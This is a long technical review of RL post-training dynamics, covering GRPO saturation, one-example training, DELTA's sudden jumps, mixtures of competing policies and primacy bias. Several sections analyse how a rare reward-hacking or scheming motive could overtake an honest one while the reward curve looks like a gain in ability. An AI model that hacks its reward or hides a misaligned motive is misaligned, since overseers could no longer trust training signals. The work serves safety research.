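In *Predictable GRPO*, Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026) measured the share of groups with identical rewards in three models trained on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The share grew during training, most visibly in DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat. They point out that a flat reward curve can mean either that training has reached a stable point or that the advantages no longer carry information.

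This gives developers a reason to stop training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement-learning post-training, recommends tracking the share of groups that give no training signal and ending a GSM8K run when accuracy levels off in the mid-nineties, because further training mostly adds noise. Like DeepSeek's early stop with reward models, this leaves little time for one solution to replace another late in training.

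### What keeps changing the model

Wang and colleagues tested which parts of the training objective produced the improvement on the sail problem. One part is an entropy term, which encourages varied responses by rewarding the model for spreading its probability over more next words. The scores below are each run's best, taken separately for MATH500 and the 2024 AIME.

| Terms in the objective | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
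|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 7.5% |
| Reward | 71.8% | 15.4% |
| Reward, weight decay | 71.4% | 16.3% |
| Reward, weight decay, KL penalty | 70.8% | 15.0% |
| Reward, weight decay, KL penalty, entropy | 74.8% | 17.5% |
| Reward, entropy | 75.6% | 17.1% |
| Weight decay, KL penalty | 39.0% | 10.0% |
| Entropy | 63.4% | 8.8% |

Reward alone accounts for most of the gain, and weight decay makes no noticeable difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that the effect differs from grokking, which they say depends heavily on weight decay.

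The effect is probably distinct from grokking, but comparing runs with and without weight decay is weak evidence for that. The experiment used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a weight-decay coefficient of 0.01, which gives a decay timescale of 100 million updates. By the paper's count of eight updates per step, 2,000 steps contain 16,000 updates, enough for weight decay to shrink the weights by 0.016%. Removing such weak decay could hardly change the outcome under any explanation, and some networks grok without weight decay. Better evidence is that the model never went through a phase of fitting its training problem while failing on new ones. Its test accuracy had almost doubled by step 60.

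The entropy term matters more for late improvement. Without it, average test accuracy rose little after step 150, roughly when training accuracy saturated. Adding it raised the average by 2.3 points, and raising the sampling temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 to make rollouts more varied added another 0.8. Wang and colleagues explain that the entropy term makes the model try different responses, some of which fail, so success stays slightly below 100% and the reward keeps producing gradients. They found that the reward part of the loss was still active after step 100.

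They conjecture that the model then drifts towards new ways of reasoning, and that the reward penalizes those that lead to a wrong answer on the training problem. This fits the results. For example, entropy without reward helped for only a few steps before the model's output became random and its test accuracy fell to zero. They did not test the conjecture directly, for example by switching off the reward at step 100 and changing nothing else.

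The model's responses to the training problem also changed long after it had mastered the problem. They became much longer from about step 1,300, and by step 1,860 they mixed the correct calculation with unintelligible text in several languages. The model still wrote readable solutions to test problems. For one equation, it tried a method it had not used at step 1,300. Words such as "recheck" also became more common in its test responses.

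The reward checked only the final answer, so the text before it could change freely as long as the answer stayed right. The entropy term favored unpredictable text. Adam scales up small gradients, which probably strengthened this effect once the reward gradient faded.

A model's reasoning can therefore change drastically while it still earns nearly full reward. This is evidence against the idea that a model stops changing once its reward saturates, but it is not a clear case of late replacement. The gibberish still contained the correct calculation, and nobody has shown that a different way of solving the problem replaced the original one. The entropy term also favors variety in general, which gives no obvious advantage to a good or a bad motive.

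### Format, prompting and the choice of model

Much of the improvement from training on one problem has little to do with mathematics. Wang and colleagues also trained the model on the sail problem with a reward of 1 for any final answer that the scoring program could read, even a wrong one. The model then reached 65.4% on MATH500, compared with 72.8% when the reward depended on the right answer. Rewarding format alone thus produced about 80% of the gain on MATH500 and two-thirds of the gain on the six benchmarks. Before training, the model repeated itself in about 40% of its MATH500 responses and often never reached an answer.

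Prompting can also produce a large gain without any training. When Wang and colleagues put the sail problem and a model-written solution in the prompt of the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its average score rose from 22.4% to 37.4%, compared with 40.2% after reinforcement learning on the same problem.

*Spurious Rewards* reports that rewards unrelated to the right answer can also improve Qwen models. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu quote its MATH500 gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B as 21.4 points with random rewards and 24.4 with one training example. They argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what a few worked examples in the prompt achieve without any further training. In the LessWrong version of their critique, they add that several published models scored lower after reinforcement learning than their starting models did when tested properly.

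Formatting explains the late gain in the sail run less well. The share of correctly formatted answers peaked by step 60 and then fell slightly while accuracy rose. Accuracy also rose when a second language model graded the answers without regard to format, from 70.6% at step 60 to 74.6% at step 1,860, so something other than format was still improving, though by only a few points.

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the one-example experiment with two general-purpose models, training each for 300 steps. For the logic tests, they trained on a logic puzzle instead of a mathematics problem. SynLogic is a collection of logic puzzles, and Operation is a set of reasoning tasks from the KOR-Bench benchmark.

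| Model and test | Before training | One example | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8% | 65.2% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2% | 69.2% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5% | 0.8% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.5% | 30.3% | 38.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Operation | 60.4% | 69.2% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic | 0.8% | 0.8% | 21.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that one example is enough only when the model is already good at the kind of task. Qwen may also have seen the test questions during pre-training. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 question, it completed the rest word for word in 21.2% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama. But neither model could complete any Operation question this way, and both still improved on those questions, so memorized test questions cannot be the whole explanation.

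The improvement on Operation may have little to do with learning to solve the selected logic puzzle. The models never solved the puzzle in the attempts sampled before training, so it gave GRPO no reward signal, at least at the start. Random rewards also raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on Operation, from 27.2% to 53.6%.

Other results also suggest that training on one example mostly brings out abilities the model already has. *ReSI-Math* (2026) started from a stronger model, and training on a randomly chosen problem raised its average score only from 53.23% to 53.31%. A problem selected to suit the model raised it to 54.16%. By contrast, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single mathematics problem can improve reasoning in many subjects more than training on thousands of examples. Such broad transfer is easier to explain if training strengthens a general habit than if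 it teaches new content.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) followed the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-2-1B through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning on arithmetic. The model's behavior changed but its internal representations did not. The study tested only one model on one task, but the result fits Runwal and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning mostly uses representations a model already has.

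Few of these experiments test late improvement, and the evidence for it outside Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is poor. Wu and colleagues trained for 300 steps, which was too short to show it. In Wang and colleagues' runs, Llama-3.2-3B began to get worse before step 200 in almost every setting. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 declined after about 100 steps when trained on one problem, but improved for longer with 4 or 16. *Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement* (2026) reports large gains from one-example training of Qwen models, but also early saturation and little further progress, which it attributes to weakening gradients. The signal calculation predicts this when nothing keeps producing failures.

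### DELTA: when the training reward itself comes late

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) use "grokking" for a different pattern. They built DELTA, a set of programming tasks meant to test whether reinforcement learning can teach a model something it could not do before. Their main experiment uses puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a string of colored tape. The model must write a program, in a language invented for the study, that accepts only robots whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

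Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct could not solve any of the 742 training puzzles in 128 attempts. Training made no progress when programs earned a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, because a group of rollouts that all fail provides no learning signal. Sun and colleagues therefore began by rewarding each program for the fraction of tests it passed. This reward levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test.

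They then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, the model solved fewer than 1% of the training puzzles. Its success rate then rose sharply and ended close to 100% on both the training puzzles and held-out puzzles of the same type. At 48 puzzles per step, those 450 steps amount to about 29 passes over the training set. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷, so even a weight-decay coefficient of 0.1 would have shrunk the weights by only 0.002% in that time.

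The reward signal is enough to explain the long plateau and the sudden jump. Each step produced 768 rollouts, so at a success rate of 0.01% only one step in 13 would include a success. As the success rate $p$ rises, useful groups become more common, and their number is roughly proportional to $p$. Each useful update also multiplies a small success rate by a similar factor, so the absolute increase is proportional to $p$ too. In a simple model with ordinary gradient steps, this gives

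$$\frac{dp}{dt} \approx k\,p^2, \qquad p(t) = \frac{p_0}{1-k\,p_0\,t}$$

where $p_0$ is the starting rate and $k$ is a constant that depends on the learning rate and the group size. The formula holds only while $p$ is small. If $p_0$ is 0.01%, the model spends 99% of the time before takeoff below 1%. Adam's scaling and the sharing of skills between puzzles would change the exact curve, but rare success that makes further success more likely can produce a sudden jump without any competition between two solutions.

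The model succeeded on the training puzzles only late, whereas in grokking training success comes early. During the plateau it had no strategy that reliably earned the reward, so the later strategy did not replace one that already succeeded in training. Whatever the model had learned for partial credit comes closest to such a strategy, but it earned almost nothing under the new reward, so ordinary learning is enough to explain why a better-rewarded strategy replaced it.

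The jump seems fairly robust. Sun and colleagues also saw it with a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model, on another family of Manufactoria puzzles, and when training on programs that simulate bouncing balls, where the original model sometimes succeeded and needed no partial credit. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) supports the use of partial credit, with a run that climbed to 68.8% from a point where almost no program passed verification. On a harder Manufactoria family, however, the partial-credit score rose slightly and then levelled off, and the model never solved a puzzle.

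Whether the model's success rate jumped could depend on what it had learned earlier. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues replaced partial credit with a sequence of easier puzzles. After a basic stage, they trained the model on one of two puzzle families of similar difficulty, then on the original target puzzles. The model reached near-complete success on the target after practicing matching color patterns, but its success rate stayed low after it practiced treating colors as binary numbers. This is evidence of path dependence within a realistic training budget, though longer training might have brought both runs to the same strategy.

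In one run on the pattern-matching puzzles, the model mastered the task, but its success collapsed when training continued. Sun and colleagues recommend stabilizing such runs or stopping them early, but they don't identify the cause. They used no KL penalty, so nothing in the objective kept the model close to an earlier version. As in Prakash and Martin's long runs, a model can apparently lose a successful solution without gaining a better one.

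DELTA's pattern could matter for alignment if a model discovered late in training how to exploit a flaw in its scoring. A rare exploit could go unnoticed for hundreds of steps, then become common quickly once the model had found it often enough. Developers would see the reward rise when this happened, but the reward curve would stay flat if one motive replaced another that earned the same reward.

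## Policies with equal reward: which one reinforcement learning keeps

A flat reward curve cannot show which of two equally rewarded motives a model has. In simple mathematical models of reinforcement learning, training favors whichever was more common at the start. A policy that starts out rare can take over late in these models only if it earns more reward than the established one.

### Reinforcement learning on a mixture of policies

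Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a language model as a mixture of complete policies. For each response, the model in effect picks policy $i$ with probability $s_i$, its share, and answers as that policy would. The policies themselves never change. Training adjusts only a logit $z_i$ for each one, and a softmax turns the logits into shares:

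$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_i s_i\,\pi_i(y\mid x), \qquad s_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ a response. Let $r_i$ be policy $i$'s average reward on the training tasks and $\bar r=\sum_i s_i r_i$ the average reward of the whole model. Raising $z_i$ increases $s_i$ at the rate $s_i(1-s_i)$ and reduces every other share $s_j$ at the rate $s_i s_j$. The effect on the average reward is therefore $s_i(1-s_i)r_i-\sum_{j\ne i}s_i s_j r_j$, which simplifies to $s_i(r_i-\bar r)$. Gradient ascent moves each logit at this rate:

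$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=s_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

A policy's logit rises if the policy earns more than the average, and it moves faster if the model already uses the policy often.

Barzdukas and colleagues prove two results for the case where the rewards are not all equal. Every policy that earns less than the best reward dies out. Among the policies that earn the best reward $r^*$, one that starts ahead of another keeps extending its relative lead. Geodesic Research, a non-profit in Cambridge, England, that studies how a model's starting point affects reinforcement learning, gives a short proof of the second result. Subtracting one logit's equation from the other's gives

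$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{s_i}{s_j}=(s_i-s_j)(r^*-\bar r)$$

which is positive as long as policy $i$ has the larger share and some worse policy remains. Once only equally rewarded policies remain, $\bar r=r^*$, every gradient is zero and the shares stop changing.

The runner-up's share falls all the way to zero, which Barzdukas and colleagues leave open but which follows from their equations. The updates $s_i(r_i-\bar r)$ add up to zero, so the sum of the logits never changes. Since the worse policies' logits fall without limit, the leader's logit must rise without limit. They also show that $e^{-z_j}-e^{-z_i}$ stays constant for two policies with equal reward. As the leader's $e^{-z_i}$ goes to zero, the runner-up's $e^{-z_j}$ approaches a positive number, so its logit stays finite while the leader's keeps growing. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach the same winner-take-all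 result for GRPO. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which speeds up or slows down all the logits together, so it changes the timing but not the path.

The takeover is slow, though. Suppose a model starts with a 90% share for a policy that always fails, and 6% and 4% shares for two policies that always succeed. The equations give the following shares as the failures disappear.

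| Failure rate | Leader's share of the successes |
|---|---|
| 90% | 60% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 97% |

Most of the shift happens while the reward is still rising. Near saturation, the failure rate has to fall by a factor of 100 to cut the runner-up's relative share by a factor of 10. A run that ended at 99% success would leave the runner-up with 8% of the successes.

In grokking, the circuit that develops later takes over because the loss keeps producing gradients after the network has fitted its data, and weight decay can favor the more efficient circuit. Nothing comparable acts on the mixture of policies. A policy that develops later and earns equal reward falls further behind while the model improves, and then its share stops changing.

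Experiments on real models support the prediction that successful solutions become less varied. In *G2RPO*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) trained two models with GRPO for eight passes over a set of mathematics problems, without a KL penalty, and grouped the correct answers by the similarity of their text. The average number of groups per problem fell from 2.35 to 1.97 in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 3.36 to 1.45 in a 14-billion-parameter one. Both models became more accurate, which should have raised the count by giving more correct answers to group. However, these averages do not show that the solution most common at the start became dominant, and two answers with similar text could come from different motives.

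### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas and colleagues tested their account on Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google. They fine-tuned it on 1,500 examples to give it two policies. "Alice" answers multiple-choice science questions correctly if the prompt begins with "Distribution: A" and refuses if it begins with "Distribution: B". "Bob" does the reverse. Each response starts with the policy's name, which shows which policy the model chose. After fine-tuning, the model used each name about half the time.

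They then applied GRPO to 480 prompts, all labeled A, for up to 500 steps. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, not on the name. The model came to answer as Alice every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on questions labeled A and fell from 0.40 to 0 on questions labeled B, even though the questions were otherwise identical. The model had scored 0.65 before any of this training, so reinforcement learning mostly recovered an ability the model already had. When they trained on prompts labeled B instead, the model came to answer as Bob, and its accuracy on A fell to zero.

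The result held in other experiments. A 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma went from 46% to 92% on the trained label and from 44% to 0% on the other. In another variant, the policies had no names, and one reasoned in English and the other in Chinese. Training only on B, where the Chinese-reasoning policy gave correct answers, raised the share of Chinese reasoning on A from 40% to 95%, and accuracy on A fell from 55% to 11%. This switch happened despite a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04.

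These experiments show that better-rewarded policies displace worse ones, since Bob earns nothing on questions labeled A. A further experiment comes closer to testing what happens between policies with equal reward. Its three policies answered questions labeled with years up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively, refused later ones, and were mixed in the proportions 80:15:5. Reinforcement learning on 2025 questions gave the second and third policies the same reward. The second started with three times the third's share and ended with 81% of the total, which is more than four times the third's share. This fits the prediction, but a single experiment on one small model is weak evidence. Training on 2026 questions afterwards raised the third policy to 96%, so the earlier training had not removed it from the model.

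### A better-rewarded policy that starts out rare

The same equations allow late replacement when rewards differ. Suppose that an honest policy earns 0.8 on average, because some tasks are too hard for it, and a reward-hacking policy always earns 1.0. Let $x$ be the hacking policy's share. The average reward is $0.8+0.2x$, so the hacking policy's logit rises at the rate $0.2x(1-x)$ and the honest policy's falls at the same rate. The share changes at $x(1-x)$ times the rate at which the gap between the logits changes, which gives

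$$\frac{dx}{dt}=0.4\,x^2(1-x)^2$$

The time for hacking to grow from a starting share $x_0$ to one half is

$$T=\frac{1}{0.4}\left[\frac{1}{x_0}-\frac{1}{1-x_0}+2\ln\frac{1-x_0}{x_0}\right]$$

The wait is about 33 time units if hacking starts at 10%, 270 if it starts at 1% and 2,530 if it starts at 0.1%. In the last case, hacking stays below 10% for 99% of the wait, while the average reward rises only from 0.80 to 0.82. Hacking then rises from 10% to 90% in only 66 units.

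A reward gap causes the long plateau and sudden change, though they look like grokking. The growth is quadratic at first, as in the simple model of DELTA's sudden jump. But here the model already has a policy that works on most tasks, so the change counts as late replacement. The change also raises the reward from 0.8 to 1.0, which developers watching the reward curve might mistake for a gain in ability.

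An early phase in which the model mostly fails can greatly lengthen the time hacking takes to overtake the honest policy. Suppose training starts with a 90% share for a policy that always fails, 9% for the honest policy and 1% for the hacking policy. In a numerical solution of the equations, the honest policy reaches 98% by about time 54, and the average reward levels off near 0.79. Hacking's share falls to about 0.3% before it recovers, and it overtakes the honest policy only at about time 1,800. With the same nine-to-one ratio of honest to hacking and no failing policy, it would have taken 33 units of time. The honest policy grows faster at first because the model samples it more often, even though each hacking attempt earns more.

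The waiting time is inversely proportional to the reward gap. With a gap of 0.001 instead of 0.2, growing from 1% to 50% takes about 54,000 time units. This matters for motives that earn almost the same reward. Geodesic suggests that a schemer sometimes defects and so accounts for good behavior slightly less reliably than an honest motive does, which could let the honest motive grow from a small start. If so, the honest motive earns slightly more reward, but the gap might be too small to matter within one run.

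The time units do not translate into training steps, because no single weight in a language model corresponds to a policy's logit. The shape of the curve also depends on the update rule. Barzdukas and colleagues point out that natural gradient ascent, which measures steps by how much they change the probabilities, leads to the replicator equation from evolutionary biology:

$$\frac{ds_i}{dt}=s_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

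In the two-policy example, hacking then takes only 23 units to grow from 1% to 50%, and 35 to grow from 0.1% to 50%. Two equally rewarded policies keep the same ratio throughout under this rule. Rad and colleagues derive the same equation for updates that penalize each step for moving away from the previous policy. Under both rules, a better-rewarded policy eventually wins and an equally rewarded latecomer never catches up. The long plateau and the leader's growing advantage are less certain predictions because they depend on which rule applies.

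A KL penalty towards a fixed reference model can stop the takeover. If the policies' outputs are easy to tell apart, the objective is highest when each policy's share is proportional to its share in the reference model times $e^{r_i/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. Hacking that makes up 0.1% of the reference model's behavior would grow only to about 5% with $\beta=0.05$. With DeepSeek-R1-Zero's coefficient of 0.001, the penalty would not prevent the takeover. Refreshing the reference model, as both DeepSeek and Runwal and colleagues did, weakens the penalty's effect further. If two policies have equal reward, the formula preserves their ratio in the reference model. In practice, a KL penalty may not preserve variety this well, since *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) analyzes a loss of diversity in training that includes one.

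### Chance

Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of rollouts, so chance affects which policy it keeps. In one of Geodesic's simulations, a policy chose among three actions, two with the same high reward and one with a lower reward. The two high-reward actions started out equally likely. They would have stayed that way with exact gradients, but with sampled rollouts, different runs ended with very different mixtures of the two. If one action was sampled more often by chance in the first few steps, it became more likely and was then sampled even more often. Larger groups of rollouts and smaller step sizes reduced the differences between runs.

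Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, found the same effect in a controlled test of GRPO with three correct outputs. When the outputs started with equal shares, which one came to dominate was arbitrary. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that, without a KL penalty and with small enough steps, GRPO eventually concentrates on a single option with probability 1.

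Lochab and colleagues argue that a correct solution cannot recover once its probability is far below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of rollouts per prompt, because the model almost never samples it. That is reasonable for a solution to one particular problem, but a general disposition is harder to lose because it can appear on any prompt. R1-Zero produced 512 rollouts per step, so a disposition present in 0.1% of them would have appeared in about 40% of the steps. It could still spread if it earned more reward than the others.

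Geodesic also simulated a faithful policy that could solve 80% of tasks and a hacking policy that always succeeded. When hacking was rare at the start, the model learned the faithful policy first, then switched to hacking with further training. With sampled rollouts, some runs found the hack much earlier, even from starting points where training on the exact gradient for the same length of time would have ended at the faithful policy. A low starting probability delays a better-rewarded hack on average but does not guarantee any particular delay.

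In a third simulation, the model chose among motives instead of actions. An aligned motive and a misaligned one produced the same behavior in training but different behavior outside it. Runs with different starting mixtures of motives had the same training curve, but only those in which the aligned motive started with a larger share than the misaligned one generalized well.

Chance should matter less for motives like these than for visibly different actions. If two motives would produce exactly the same text, including the reasoning, no rollout can favor one over the other. Each update assigns credit to both in proportion to their shares, so with small steps the motive with the larger share keeps it. Chance can reverse their order only if the two motives sometimes produce different text.

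Chance matters more when reward plateaus below its maximum. If two remaining policies each succeed 80% of the time, their expected updates are zero, but individual rollouts still succeed or fail, so each batch shifts the policies' shares slightly. Rad and colleagues compare this with genetic drift, the random change of gene frequencies in a finite population. Drift could replace a good motive with a bad one or the reverse, but it would seldom make a rare motive dominant. If drift leaves a policy's expected share unchanged, its probability of eventually taking over equals its current share, so a policy with a 0.1% share has a one in a thousand chance.

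The algorithm itself can also introduce bias. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found evidence that clipping and normalization, which GRPO uses, can change a model's performance even when rewards are random. In practice, then, training may favor some policies over others with the same average reward. But if every rollout in every group earns the same reward, the advantages are zero and this bias disappears.

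### Why varied tasks might favor reward-seeking

In the mixture model, each policy's reward is fixed. *Physics of RL*, an essay on how reward-seeking might emerge, lets policies improve as they compete. It divides rollouts into those that reason about how to get reward and those that rely on skills specific to the task. If a fraction $p$ of the rollouts is reward-seeking, the average reward on a task is

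$$p\,a+(1-p)\,b$$

where $a$ is the average reward of the reward-seeking rollouts and $b$ that of the others. The reward-seeking fraction grows while $a$ exceeds $b$. But both skills improve with practice, and both can reach full reward. Once they do, the gap is gone and $p$ stops changing. Reward-seeking can therefore win if it starts with a large advantage and the ordinary skill improves slowly, or if it improves fast enough to overtake the ordinary skill. In either case it has to win before both skills saturate, so the model gives no support to late replacement between two perfected policies.

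More varied tasks help reward-seeking if the habit carries over from one task to another and task-specific skills do not. In the simplest case, with $N$ similar tasks and complete transfer of the habit, the reward-seeking fraction $p$ grows according to $dp/dt\approx Nkp^2$ while it is small, where $k$ depends on the skill gap and the learning rate. Starting from $p_0$, the habit takes over in a time of about $1/(Nkp_0)$. Ordinary skills improve at the same speed however many tasks there are, so the number of tasks needed for reward-seeking to take over first is roughly proportional to $1/p_0$. The essay's simulations also give a nearly straight line when these two quantities are shown on a log-log plot.

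*Physics of RL* calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that ordinary improvement at a task does not help the reward-seeking rollouts at all. One commenter argues that the model should also include a penalty for each skill. If reward-seeking carries over well between tasks, it could reach the same performance with a smaller total penalty, but if it depends on task-specific skill everywhere, it might not add enough performance to offset its own penalty. The same commenter notes that arithmetic probably also carries over to many tasks without being a form of reward-seeking, so broad transfer alone does not distinguish reward-seeking from ordinary skills. Young, the lead author of Geodesic's simulations, likewise predicts that reinforcement learning selects for early forms of training-gaming. OpenAI's observation that later checkpoints sided with the grader more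 often fits both predictions, but it comes from a single run that did not vary the diversity of the tasks. *Physics of RL* proposes a more direct test, in which researchers would give a model a measured tendency to reason about reward and then train it on growing sets of tasks.

### How well the assumptions hold

The assumption that policies are fixed matters most in the hacking example. While hacking is rare, the honest policy may have plenty of time to get better at the tasks, which would narrow the reward gap. If the gap shrinks exponentially with a time constant of less than about 2,530 units, hacking that starts at 0.1% never reaches 50%. Training can also make the model better at hacking, which would widen the gap.

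In a real network, the policies also share weights. An honest policy and a hacking policy rely on much of the same knowledge, so an update that rewards one can strengthen the other. This makes it harder to predict which policy will grow, and it affects which tasks that policy grows on. Suppose the honest policy's average of 0.8 means that it always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Hacking earns nothing extra on the tasks the honest policy solves, but on the others GRPO gives a rare successful hack a large advantage. Whether a model learns to hack only on the tasks it can't solve honestly or on all of them then depends on how hacking generalizes. In the experiments with Alice and Bob, the choice of name did carry over to prompts not used in the reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning had made the two policies easy to tell apart and to switch between.

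Regularization could in principle help a policy that appears late and earns equal reward, since nothing opposes regularization once the reward gradient is gone. At published settings, however, weight decay is too weak to help much. A policy with a 0.1% share has a logit gap of about 6.9. Over 10,000 steps, decay could shrink that gap by about 2%, which would raise the policy's share only to 0.115%.

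An entropy term is a more serious possibility. Lochab and colleagues prove that, if the term is small enough, the best policy spreads its probability evenly over all correct responses. This would help a rare solution method recover. But the term depends only on the responses, so it would favor whichever motive produced more varied text and would not favor either of two motives that produced the same text.

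The mixture model cannot produce a policy that was absent at the start. Rad and colleagues derive the same limit for GRPO, where a solution with zero initial probability stays at zero. Language models give almost every response some tiny probability, so in practice the limit is what training has time to find. In DELTA, for example, a model learned to solve puzzles it had never solved at the start. A new motive might likewise form from simpler habits during a run, and its starting share would then be a poor predictor of its chances.

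OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that an initial lead always grows. OpenAI made three versions of a pre-trained model similar in size to its o4-mini. It trained one further on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well and another on the same number about AIs that behave badly, while the third skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, without safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the version trained on good behavior still scored best and the one trained on bad behavior worst. In more realistic tests of conversation and tool use, these two versions showed no consistent difference. On nearly all the conversation tests, all three versions became better aligned during reinforcement learning.

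If the documents had given a good or bad motive a head start and reward had been neutral between them, amplification would have widened the difference. Reward may not have been neutral, or the documents may have taught the model what to expect of AIs in stories without changing its behavior on real tasks. OpenAI's results do not distinguish between these explanations.

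## Training on data that shifts: when early learning persists

The models of competing policies hold the tasks fixed. In real post-training, developers change the tasks, and the language model's responses change as it learns. New data can expose a flaw in an early solution, so that training again favors replacing it. But networks also tend to reuse what they learned first, even when the new data would support something better. Small networks show both effects, and the few tests on language models suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly builds on what the model has already learned.

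### Which early solutions persist

A network shows primacy bias if early training on one set of data leaves it worse at a later task than a freshly initialized network would be. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced an extreme case with a simulated four-legged robot learning to run. After the robot had collected 100 data points, they updated its network 100,000 times on only those points and then resumed normal training. The network had still not recovered after almost a million new data points. In a milder case, they gave a fresh network the data that a failing agent had collected. The fresh network learned the task quickly, which showed that the data was good enough but the first network could no longer learn from it.

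Loss of plasticity is the more general decline in a network's ability to learn from new data. It differs from forgetting, in which a network loses old skills. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers now attribute plasticity loss less to early overfitting than to measurable changes such as inactive neurons and growing weights.

Some early solutions persist much more than others. In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier for 1,000 epochs on data that started out incomplete or wrongly labeled and gradually became correct, then for another 1,500 epochs on the full, correct dataset. Final training accuracy was almost the same as if the data had been complete and correct from the start, but test accuracy was markedly lower.

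To find out why early learning persists, Igl and colleagues varied how useful the early features were for the final task. Features that supported only about 30% accuracy did little lasting harm, because the network learned new ones. Features that supported about 60% did the most damage, because they were good enough for the network to build on instead of replacing. When the researchers trained a fresh network to copy the damaged network's answers on the training images, the copy generalized as well as a network that had seen only correct data.

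This result is evidence against expecting later training to replace early learning by default. The network trained for 1,500 epochs on repeated data with weight decay and still kept the worse solution. Nobody has shown that dispositions behave like image features, but if they do, the early motive most likely to last is one that already earns nearly full reward.

### The effective learning rate

In the Google DeepMind paper *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) propose that grokking and recovery from primacy bias are the same process. In grokking, a network overwrites the random features it started with, while under shifting data it has to overwrite features it has already learned. If they are right, whatever speeds up grokking should also reduce primacy bias.

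Their candidate is the effective learning rate, which measures the size of an update relative to the size of the weights. In a network whose outputs do not depend on the overall scale of its weights $w$, only the direction of $w$ matters, and a step of a given length turns a long vector less than a short one. For Adam-like optimizers, whose steps have roughly the same length whatever the size of the gradient, the effective learning rate is

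$$\tilde\eta = \frac{\eta}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

where $\eta$ is the ordinary learning rate. For plain gradient descent the denominator is $\lVert w\rVert^2$, because the gradient itself also shrinks as the weights grow. If the weights grow during training, the effective learning rate falls even when $\eta$ stays the same. On this account, weight decay promotes grokking by keeping the weights small enough for updates to change the network's features.

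Lyle and colleagues propose re-warming, which controls the effective learning rate directly. After each update, the training program rescales every layer's weights to their initial norm, so that the effective learning rate depends only on $\eta$. At chosen times, or when a jump in the loss suggests that the data has changed, the program raises $\eta$ and then lets it fall again. The high rate helps the network leave its current solution, and the low rate then allows fine adjustments.

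### Three tests of re-warming

The first test used a transformer with one attention block, trained for a million steps on 20% of the pairs in addition modulo 117. Almost all the networks fitted the training data within about 1,000 steps. Networks whose weights were periodically rescaled to their initial norm generalized quickly and consistently, while those whose norm was free to change needed strong weight decay to do as well. Like Prieto and colleagues' networks, the rescaled networks could grok without a falling norm.

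However, a high effective learning rate can move a network away from its first solution without leading it to a better one. When Lyle and colleagues added normalization layers to the same network, rescaling prevented generalization completely. The new layers enlarged the inputs to the attention heads, which made attention too sharply focused to train well, and the fixed norm kept the attention weights from shrinking to compensate. The network generalized again once they applied weight decay to the normalization layers' scale parameters.

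With that correction in place, they trained networks at a learning rate too low for grokking and raised it after increasingly long waits. Even after several hundred thousand steps, raising it to 0.01 led to grokking. Raising it to 0.001 did not, and it changed the network's internal activity much less. A long-lasting memorized solution can therefore still be easy to replace if the updates are large enough.

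The ratio of learning rate to weight norm cannot be the only factor. If it were, halving the norm would help as much as doubling the learning rate. But in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, the norm affected the delay far more than the learning rate did. Differences in the ranges tested might explain part of that gap, but the failure with normalization layers also shows that the size of particular weights has its own effects.

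The second test is closer to replacing a learned disposition, because the network begins with features learned from real data. Lyle and colleagues trained image classifiers for 70 epochs on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, then for 70 more on all of it. Networks that start on a small part of the data usually end with lower test accuracy. When the researchers rescaled the weights and raised the learning rate a second time, final accuracy was the same whatever the starting fraction. Raising the learning rate without controlling the norm of the weights changed the features less and left a gap in accuracy. Under some settings, the gap closed only when the learning rate's second peak was higher than its first, so replacing learned features can require larger updates than learning them did.

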